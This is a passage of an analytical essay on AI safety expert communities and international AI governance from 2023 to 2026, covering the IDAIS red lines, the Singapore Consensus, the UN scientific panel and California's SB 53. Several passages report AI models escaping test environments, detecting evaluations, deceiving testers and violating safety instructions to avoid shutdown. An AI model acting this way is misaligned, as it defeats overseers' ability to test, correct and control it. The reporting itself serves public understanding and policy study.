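The community's members share a value, the prevention of a global catastrophe. Other AI experts object to the priority this gives to future dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, answered the pause letter within days. They wrote that AI was already doing harm because of choices made by people and companies. They pointed to exploited workers, mass theft of data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products, and they regarded talk of powerful digital minds as a distraction.

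Some philosophers would settle the quarrel by widening the field. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any project that aims to reduce harm from AI should count as AI safety, because this would put work on bias and privacy in the same field as work on catastrophes. They acknowledge that many researchers and organisations do not use the term this way. A 2026 list of research priorities from an international meeting in Singapore goes some way in this direction, covering sexual abuse imagery and users' mental health as well as loss of control. Members of a wider field would still have to decide what officials should deal with first, and they do not agree on that.

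Their causal beliefs diverge even more. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Because these opinions change quickly, they may have changed again since the survey.

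At a meeting in New Delhi in February 2026, a moderator asked who saw at least a 10 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of AI. Almost everyone raised a hand, according to *International researchers warn of loss of control due to Open Claw* (Peer, 2026). The meeting was a gathering of people critical of AI, so the result is weak evidence of opinion in the wider field.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is among the doubters. In 2026 several AI models broke out of badly secured test environments and into outside computer systems. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that LeCun regards such incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of an existential risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).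 They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when inventors produce them quickly. They think governments should make society more resilient, and that trying to confine AI to a few trusted companies would concentrate power dangerously.

The incidents show that AI models can already do serious damage without anybody intending it, but they do not settle the dispute with LeCun, which is about systems that nobody has built yet. LeCun can answer that engineers should build better test environments, and Hinton can reply that a more capable model would escape from those too. Nuclear strategists similarly disagreed about a kind of war that had never been fought.

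Shared standards of validity are the community's weakest feature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes AI auditing as an immature field, with persistent gaps between benchmark results and systems' reliability in practice. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not predict behaviour outside it. The seismologists of 1959 disagreed over which instruments to trust, but recording did not change how the rock behaved.

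The community has the outline of a policy enterprise, since its members broadly want independent testing and reports of serious incidents. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. But members have never agreed on whether to stop building more powerful systems. The heads of the three companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction but not the letter asking for a pause. The AI risk community as a whole is therefore closer to a coalition than to an epistemic community. A smaller group within it, the scientists who meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, fits Haas's definition better.

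### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started these dialogues, known as IDAIS, in 2023. Zhang had been president of Baidu, the Chinese internet company. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the meetings. Its director, Fynn Heide, had co-written *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers that drew on research about Track 2 diplomacy. The scientists usually talk in private for a day or more, then agree on and sign a statement. At several meetings they then presented the statement to officials, which moved those meetings from Track 2 towards Track 1.5.

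| Meeting | What the participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated international action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, registration of the largest training runs, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency preparedness agreements, proof of safety before deployment, and funds for research on verification |
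| Shanghai, July 2025 | Red lines that governments can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI |

The first statement warned that AI might soon help terrorists to develop weapons of mass destruction and that future systems might escape human control, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The participants released it on the eve of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Beijing meeting was more specific. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets these limits:

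- **Replication and improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create others as capable, without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
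- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

Several of these lines prohibit an ability, so a developer would have to show that a model cannot do something, not only that it never has. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also set no measurable limit. By contrast, the United States proposed in 1960 to ban underground nuclear tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which gave experts on both sides a specific number to debate.

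The Venice meeting tried to make the red lines workable. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model is approaching a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment, and monitoring would continue after release. The statement acknowledges that the thresholds build on AI companies' voluntary policies, but the scientists were asking governments to make them binding.

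The Beijing statement called for reliable tests for the red lines before there was a serious risk of crossing them. By the Shanghai meeting sixteen months later, there was evidence of deception by models, but there was still no agreed test. The scientists at Shanghai believed that some models already had the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control.

The London statement concentrates on misuse and adds no red lines. Its signatories predict that within a year, by April 2027, people outside government with minimal resources will have some state-level means of cyberattack (full text in Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). They want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger tests and delay a model's release, and to write those levels into a legal compact. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because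 developers cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. The signatories also recommend two measures against biological attacks: mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and the removal of dangerous material from the data used to train open-weight models.

### Who signed, and who listened

Most of the signatories are academics, but some have had close ties to governments or companies. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as a signatory in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Beijing signatories also include senior figures from two Chinese AI developers, the head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The Western companies with the most advanced models have had little part in the statements. Nobody who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed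 in Beijing, though Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai.

The organisers' own accounts are the main evidence of how officials reacted. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that in Beijing the scientists met senior Chinese officials and executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai. It says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it names none of them and mentions no decision that followed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton also spoke privately with Chinese officials around the time of the Shanghai meeting.

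The red lines did appear in other experts' proposals, but much of this uptake came from the same community that had proposed them. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation whose founder later signed an IDAIS statement, recommended them as a model at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, cites the first two IDAIS statements. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* notes that many of them had signed the IDAIS list, and predicted that American opposition would prevent much concrete action.

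### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has organised a larger and more cautious exchange. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, over 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on research priorities in April 2025. Participants at a second meeting in May 2026 updated these priorities. Contributors in 2026 included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and Korean government safety institutes. All took part as individuals. A small team wrote the draft, sent it to a steering committee and every participant, and revised it over several rounds until it contained points of broad consensus.

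The organisers made agreement easier by leaving out AI policy. Casper and Mindermann say the text is "not a policy document". It recommends research that would serve every country, such as work on tests that still function when a model detects that it is being tested, and compares this to how Boeing and Airbus share safety information. In 1958 Dulles also told the American scientists to treat their work as purely technical, but they ended up choosing a detection threshold for their governments. The Singapore group avoided this by recommending research on risk thresholds without setting any. The drawback is that a government can endorse the whole document without changing anything it does.

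Eight of the fourteen members of Singapore's steering committee, including all four IDAIS founders, have also signed at least one IDAIS statement, so agreement between the two processes is not independent confirmation.

### Talks on military AI and a shared glossary

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held Track 2 talks on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general who then led Brookings, and Fu Ying were prominent early participants. R. David Edelman of MIT has taken part for seven years. He discussed the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), which attributes their survival to mutual interest rather than trust, since both governments see that AI could lead to unintended escalation. Participants could discuss such problems before their governments had settled positions on them.

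In 2024 the two sides published a glossary of AI terms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American may propose talks on AI safety with accidents in mind, and a Chinese official may think the proposal is about national security. A glossary can prevent this kind of misunderstanding, though it can't resolve conflicting interests.

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a subject close to what participants in these talks had discussed for years. But the United States had already adopted this rule for its own weapons in 2022, so American officials did not need to get the idea from the talks. It is also hard to credit an idea to any one dialogue when there were so many. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites a count by Concordia AI of 12 such Track 2 dialogues between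 China and the West.

Participants in a dialogue between rivals also have to protect secrets, and a method that makes an AI system safer may make it more useful to an army. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American policy institute IAPS, suggests discussing methods that do little to improve a system's other abilities, such as ways to detect unusual behaviour. Participants can also discuss how a catastrophic accident might happen, without revealing how anybody's model works.

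### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

The first group of AI experts to campaign for arms control focused on battlefield robots. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They wanted to prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The committee helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments began discussing such weapons at the United Nations the following year. The talks produced no ban in their first decade, partly because decisions require consensus.

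ICRAC combines expertise with a moral objection to letting machines kill, so it is partly an advocacy network. Its members have also done technical work. A remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can look identical, so in 2013 Altmann and Mark Gubrud, another physicist, proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each human decision to attack, which inspectors could check later. Governments would have to give inspectors some of their most sensitive military records, which few would do willingly.

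Nuclear experts have mostly worried about the use of AI in warning and command. Michael Klare's *Assessing the Dangers*, a 2023 report for the Arms Control Association, warned that automated systems could speed up a crisis until leaders had too little time to think. AI was on the agenda when the Nobel laureates met nuclear experts in Chicago in July 2025. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told *WIRED* afterwards that the discussion suffers because nobody really knows what AI is. Almost everyone wants humans to control nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether human control rules out a program that sorts radar data or one that recommends a response.

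*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models played the leaders of countries in simulated crises. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of 12 models found similar behaviour. The results are a reason not to let a chatbot advise a president in a crisis. They are weaker evidence about military systems, which developers would build and test differently. The models studied are also now old.

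In April 2026 more than 100 nuclear, biological and AI experts met at Asilomar to start a regular forum modelled on Pugwash. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, call for restraint before a technology is in military use and hard to restrict. The conference secretariat later issued seven principles, one of which would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control. Several AI companies and states have endorsed the forum. But negotiators at that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from the draft final document, and then failed to agree on any document.

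### Experts on the payroll

Most nuclear advisers worked for governments, universities or contractors, and governments owned the weapons. Private companies, by contrast, build the leading AI models and employ many of the people who understand them best. Wilson's complaint that contractors' money shaped the arms controllers' advice applies at least as strongly to AI, since a researcher may hold shares in the company whose product she assesses. Employees have sometimes taken positions their employers did not. Senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, for instance, signed the 2025 call for red lines, but none of the three chief executives did.

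AI companies usually learn of a danger long before governments can respond, but they have often stopped short of restricting models that earn them money, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. But the article also reports that several laboratories recently added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

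Control of the data is probably a bigger difference than control of salaries. A seismologist in Norway could record a Soviet test without Moscow's permission, but a scientist outside an AI company needs the company's permission to study an unreleased model. Governments can also interfere. Until October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. The nearest nuclear parallel is the agreement that let American seismologists into Kazakhstan. Even there, the seismologists brought their own instruments and could check their results against stations abroad, while outside testers of an AI model have no second source.

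### No seismic wave

Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. A 1987 treaty banned one of two Soviet missiles that looked alike from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. AI has no comparable measurement. Researchers can examine the inner workings of a neural network, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

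Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so the data centres involved are hard to hide. Power use can reveal that a data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are training a weather model or a system that finds weaknesses in software. Similarly, in 1958 the American monitoring system could detect an underground explosion but not identify it. Better training methods can also produce the same ability with fewer chips, roughly as if each new generation of bombs made a smaller signal.

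Several groups are looking for substitutes. The Venice statement lists audits by outsiders, software that records what a developer did, and devices on the chips. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out independent checks that do not expose a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. She concedes that verification cannot remove politics, because somebody still has to decide where the red lines go and where the test data comes from. Inspection quotas were also a political question in the test-ban talks.

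### Lessons from nuclear arms control, and objections

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, drew three lessons from nuclear history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). The spread of a weapon is not inevitable, because norms and institutions can slow it. Organised epistemic communities can help bring about arms control. Accidents are normal in systems so complex that small failures combine in unforeseen ways, and nuclear forces have had many near misses. Maas concludes that many military AI systems will have such accidents too, so promises of meaningful human control will often be inadequate. This conclusion is awkward for the Asilomar forum, which relies on that promise for nuclear weapons, because an officer with the final decision may still act on a machine's mistake.

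The second lesson needs the most qualification, because the Soviet leaders who accepted limits on missile defence also had their own reasons. Bengio makes a similar argument about interests in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, saying that each country wants the other to follow some rules and that nuclear risks became manageable in this way. He may be right, but the superpowers were nearly equal when they agreed to the ABM Treaty, and a government that expects to win the race for advanced AI has less reason to bargain.

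A common objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that AI is a general technology with great civilian value, more like electricity than a weapon. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and it is used throughout both the armed forces and the economy. Shaw and colleagues observe that AI fits this description very well. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison added in 2023 that AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The ABM Treaty took two and a half years of formal talks, and an AI agreement that took as long might regulate systems no longer in use.

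Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear comparison because the stakes are similar, nuclear history offers the longest record of hostile powers building verifiable agreements, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas of deterrence. The second reason is the best, while familiarity is a poor reason to use an analogy and can mislead. One proposal they cite, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, adapts mutual nuclear deterrence. Any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. But the rivals would have to notice the attempt in time, which is difficult without a physical signature, and a state that feared sabotage might hide its work or speed it up.

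They also accept that it may be too early for formal limits on AI and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. A government could, for example, tell a rival how it tests military AI before use. This needs much less verification than a treaty limit, and a government that regretted it could stop.

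## Expert assessments of AI and their use by governments, 2023–2026

The AI scientists who met privately in Beijing and Venice chose their own questions, and no government had to respond to their statements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a scientific assessment, a review in which experts state what the evidence shows, how sure they are and where they disagree. Yoshua Bengio chaired the resulting International AI Safety Report, which had an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

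The United Nations has since set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) traces it to a group of advisers whom Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023. In September 2024 they recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue among governments. Member states endorsed both ideas that month, and the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The advisers clearly influenced the design, although Guterres had chosen them and the UN had an obvious interest in a larger role. The panel has 40 members, with Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

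### How experts make an assessment

An assessment's mandate determines what the experts may study and what kind of answer they may give. Neither AI body may tell governments which policy to choose. The UN resolution also limits its panel to non-military uses of AI, so the panel cannot examine autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command.

The experts then review existing research rather than run their own experiments. Climate scientists can rely mostly on peer-reviewed articles, but AI changes too fast for that. The references in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) therefore include unreviewed papers, news stories and documents from AI companies. This is probably unavoidable, but it means that the companies supply some of the evidence about themselves.

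The two procedures differ mainly in their authors and reviewers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a useful comparison because it gives governments much more control.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Two UN agencies, 1988 |
| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
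| Authors | A team of over 30 under the chair | 40 members with three-year terms | Hundreds of scientists, mostly from government nominations |
| Outside review | Specialists, then government nominees, companies and civil society | Wider consultation to follow the preliminary report | Several rounds, open to experts and governments |
| Governments' control of the text | None | None | Line-by-line approval of the summary |

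Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated the advisory panel for the second edition of the safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided whether and how to use it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that commented on the draft.

Each body must also handle disagreement among its members. The safety report carries a notice that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, including the chair. The UN panel works by "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. Members can therefore disagree with a sentence without leaving the panel or delaying the report, but readers cannot tell which sentences members disputed.

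### The vote on the panel's members

Guterres recommended 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The General Assembly usually approves such lists without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for one. The Assembly appointed the 40 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as Newsday reported, and so did China and Russia.

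The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, but a government that expects to lead in AI could reasonably fear that an official list of dangers would help others argue for rules.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) records more specific concerns from two supporters of the panel. Ukraine had reservations about the Russian member, who it said had close links with state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and settling disagreements. China asked the panel to make capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI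 skills and equipment, a core issue, an example of how governments can try to influence which questions a panel studies even when they cannot dictate its conclusions.

### What the two reports found

Both reports describe AI models as improving quickly but unevenly. According to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2026 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The United Nations panel reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months.

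They also agree that tests have become less reliable. Models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, and some have deceived their testers. In laboratory experiments, models have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Outsiders depend heavily on developers for information, because government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share.

The UN panel covers a wider range of topics. It finds that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the staff to assess the most advanced models. Models are also more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English.

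The panel acknowledges several gaps in the evidence. One study found that employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on jobs or wages. Economists do not yet know whether faster work on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive. AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but the panel considers the extent of the danger poorly understood. It counts over 40 types of rules and voluntary commitments for governing AI, but finds little evidence on whether they work.

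Neither report predicts how far AI will advance. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow by 2030, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The pace of progress is the most important question for a government because these possibilities call for very different policies, but it is also one of the questions experts are least able to answer.

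The two reports do not independently confirm each other. Bengio leads both bodies, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel also cites the safety report for several of its central claims.

### Authority without legal power

Neither AI body can compel a government to act, but some scientific bodies have become very influential without legal power. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, which began in 1928 at a congress of radiologists, recommends limits on radiation exposure that governments and UN agencies write into their own rules. The commission advises that workers receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years. Most countries have adopted this limit, though the United States still allows 50 in a year. The commission's authority comes from decades of specialised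 work, criticism from other professional bodies and public pressure on those who ignored it.

A separate UN committee has assessed the scientific evidence on radiation since 1955 and leaves the limits to others. AI now has two bodies like this committee but no equivalent of the commission that recommends radiation limits. The scientists who proposed red lines for AI in Beijing tried to fill that role, but their limits were not numerical, and no government routinely follows them.

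The IPCC gains authority in a different way. Governments approve its summary line by line, so they can hardly disown the findings afterwards. The process is slow, with a full round of reports taking about six years, and delegates argue over politically awkward wording. At the launch of the UN report, an AFP journalist pointed out that decades of explaining climate science had not been enough, and asked whether a panel that could not make recommendations would do any better. According to a United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that people distort the truth when they mix it with preferences, and cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. In his view, politicians would have less reason to fight over the facts if the panel left policy to them.

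Bengio's separation of science from policy is sensible but hard to maintain. The panel's report says that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems, and describes a platform at the UN as a promising place for governments, scientists and developers to talk. Both statements amount to recommendations, and the second would enlarge the UN, which set up the panel. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) records that Guterres introduced the report by telling governments "Do not wait". The Group of Scientific Experts, which designed the seismic network for the nuclear test ban, could avoid policy more easily because its task was much narrower.

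### When the evidence comes too late

Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may lose the chance to prevent harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that if governments act early, they may entrench measures that turn out not to work.

Evidence about AI's effects can be out of date by the time it is published. Bengio said at the launch that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years. The UN panel cites research that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly 6- to 23-fold during an 18-month study. Even if the study measured the effect of its models perfectly, its results might have little bearing on the models on sale when it was published. Not every effect of AI grows this fast, however,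 because businesses adopt new tools slowly.

The atomic scientists faced a milder version of this problem. The experts who met in Geneva in 1958 based their advice on one contained underground explosion, and new tests undermined that advice within months. Better measurements then brought them closer to a stable answer because the rock under Nevada had not changed. Reaching a stable answer is harder for AI researchers because developers keep replacing the systems being measured.

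Bengio's answer is that governments should choose policies that make sense under several possible futures. A country could, for example, train officials to test AI models, which would be useful whether progress slows or accelerates. This does not help much with expensive choices such as delaying a model's release, which could prove wise or wasteful depending on how AI develops. An Al Jazeera journalist raised this kind of choice at the launch. He said that the American government had just withdrawn and reinstated two advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, and asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Both co-chairs replied that recommendations were not their role.

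A government can also make rules mainly to produce evidence. California did this in 2025, after its governor vetoed a stricter bill and asked experts for advice.

### From a veto to a law in California

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. It would have required developers to write safety plans, have outsiders audit them, and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm, and let the state sue those who broke the rules. Newsom objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings.

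After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked several experts to help develop an alternative. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Li had publicly opposed the bill, so Newsom could expect at least some sympathy for his veto. The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June.

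The experts argued that the public needed more information from developers, but they did not support or oppose any bill. They cited tobacco and oil companies as a warning, because those companies had known about the harm their products did long before the public could prove it. Wiener had introduced a modest new bill, SB 53, in January. In July he expanded it and cited the experts' report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

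| What the experts recommended | Vetoed bill, SB 1047 | Law, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should disclose how they manage risks | Safety plan, with a redacted copy for the public | Large developers publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model |
| Outsiders should check developers' claims | Yearly independent audits from 2026 | No compulsory audits; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
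| The law should protect whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Protection for employees who work on serious risks, and anonymous channels at large developers |
| Developers should report harmful incidents to the government | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Thresholds should combine computing power with other measures, and stay adjustable | 10²⁶ computing operations and a training cost above $100 million | 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties for companies with revenue above $500 million; yearly review |

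The experts did not originate most of the law, but they may have helped decide which parts of the old bill survived. Most of the ideas in the table were already in the bill that Newsom had vetoed, and Wiener had added protection for whistleblowers to SB 53 in late February, before the experts circulated their draft. The evidence for their influence is that Newsom had asked for their advice, the law's opening findings praise their principles, and Wiener added the rules on disclosure and incidents within weeks of their report.

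The governor's stated reason for the veto does not explain the difference between the two texts very well, because SB 53, the law he signed, also applies only to the largest models and uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It omits the provisions developers had disliked most: the power to stop a dangerous release, the shutdown requirement and the audits. The state mostly did not follow the experts' advice where it conflicted with the companies' interests. The experts had recommended independent checks, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have introduced audits from 2030, but the legislature removed them.

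Other events made the law easier to pass. Several leading companies had already promised to publish safety frameworks, so SB 53 required little of them that was new. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California would probably have passed some law on AI safety without the experts' report. The report gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a milder version of the bill he had rejected, and its emphasis on transparency probably influenced what the new law required.

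SB 53 responds to the evidence dilemma because a state that receives incident reports can learn how often models fail before it decides on stricter rules. But the evidence still comes from developers. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation, but it has no measurements of its own for detecting missing or misleading reports.

### Governments test models together

Some governments have begun testing AI models themselves. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In November 2024 the institutes of nine countries and the European Union formed a network. In the network's first joint exercise, Britain, Singapore and the United States tested one of Meta's Llama models.

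A larger exercise, which Singapore led, examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Institutes and partners from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They chose two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
2. They translated prompts into ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu, which gave more than 6,000 new prompts.
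3. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.
4. Another language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers also rated the answers.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automatic judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. The judge's assessments did not always match those of the human reviewers. The participants also found that literal translations were not good enough, because a question about fraud or a local law may make little sense in another country.

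The second result may be the most useful, because an institute that relied on an automatic judge could report that a model was safe in Telugu when the judge had scored it wrongly. Seismologists learned similar things about their instruments in the 1980s, when they exchanged earthquake recordings before any treaty depended on the readings. The AI institutes were also testing methods, not deciding whether a company could sell its model, so participants had little reason to defend a particular score.

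Open-weight models made the exercise possible because an institute in Nairobi could repeat a test from Singapore without a company's permission. Most of the strongest models are not open, and institutes can test those before release only if the developers give them access. A method that works on a downloaded model may help an institute ask for the right kind of access. But even when several institutes agree on how to test a model, they have no power to delay its release.

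### What governments did in Geneva

On 6 and 7 July 2026, days after the UN panel published its report, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. The purpose of the Dialogue was to discuss what to do about the evidence the panel had been asked to present.

The participants discussed the findings under four headings: the opportunities of AI and their wider implications, the gap between countries with and without AI capacity, safety, and human rights. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* describes what they said. Lacina Koné, who heads an alliance for digital development in Africa, said that people want better jobs, health care and schools, not better AI. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research institute in Goa, pointed out that many countries lack the capacity to oversee AI and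 that this problem gets little attention. Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued for connecting national approaches through shared standards and evidence without making them uniform.

IISD (2026) reports that Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities. Neither account of the meeting mentions a decision, a commitment of money or an agreed limit. That is a meagre result for anyone who expected rules, but governments had received the report only five days earlier, and few could have studied it and agreed on a position by then.

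The emphasis in Geneva also suggests that governments picked from the report what they already cared about. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* reports that Estonia's ambassador Rein Tammsaar, a co-chair of the Dialogue, told Kawamori before the meeting that developing countries feared AI would leave them behind permanently. They had made the same case when the Assembly appointed the panel, before the panel had written anything. The report gave them supporting figures on computing power and languages, which are useful in a negotiation but are weak evidence that the experts changed anyone's mind. The next annual report will come before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. If governments then adopt something specific that the panel proposed or measured, its influence will be easier to judge.

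### Slowness, balance and consensus

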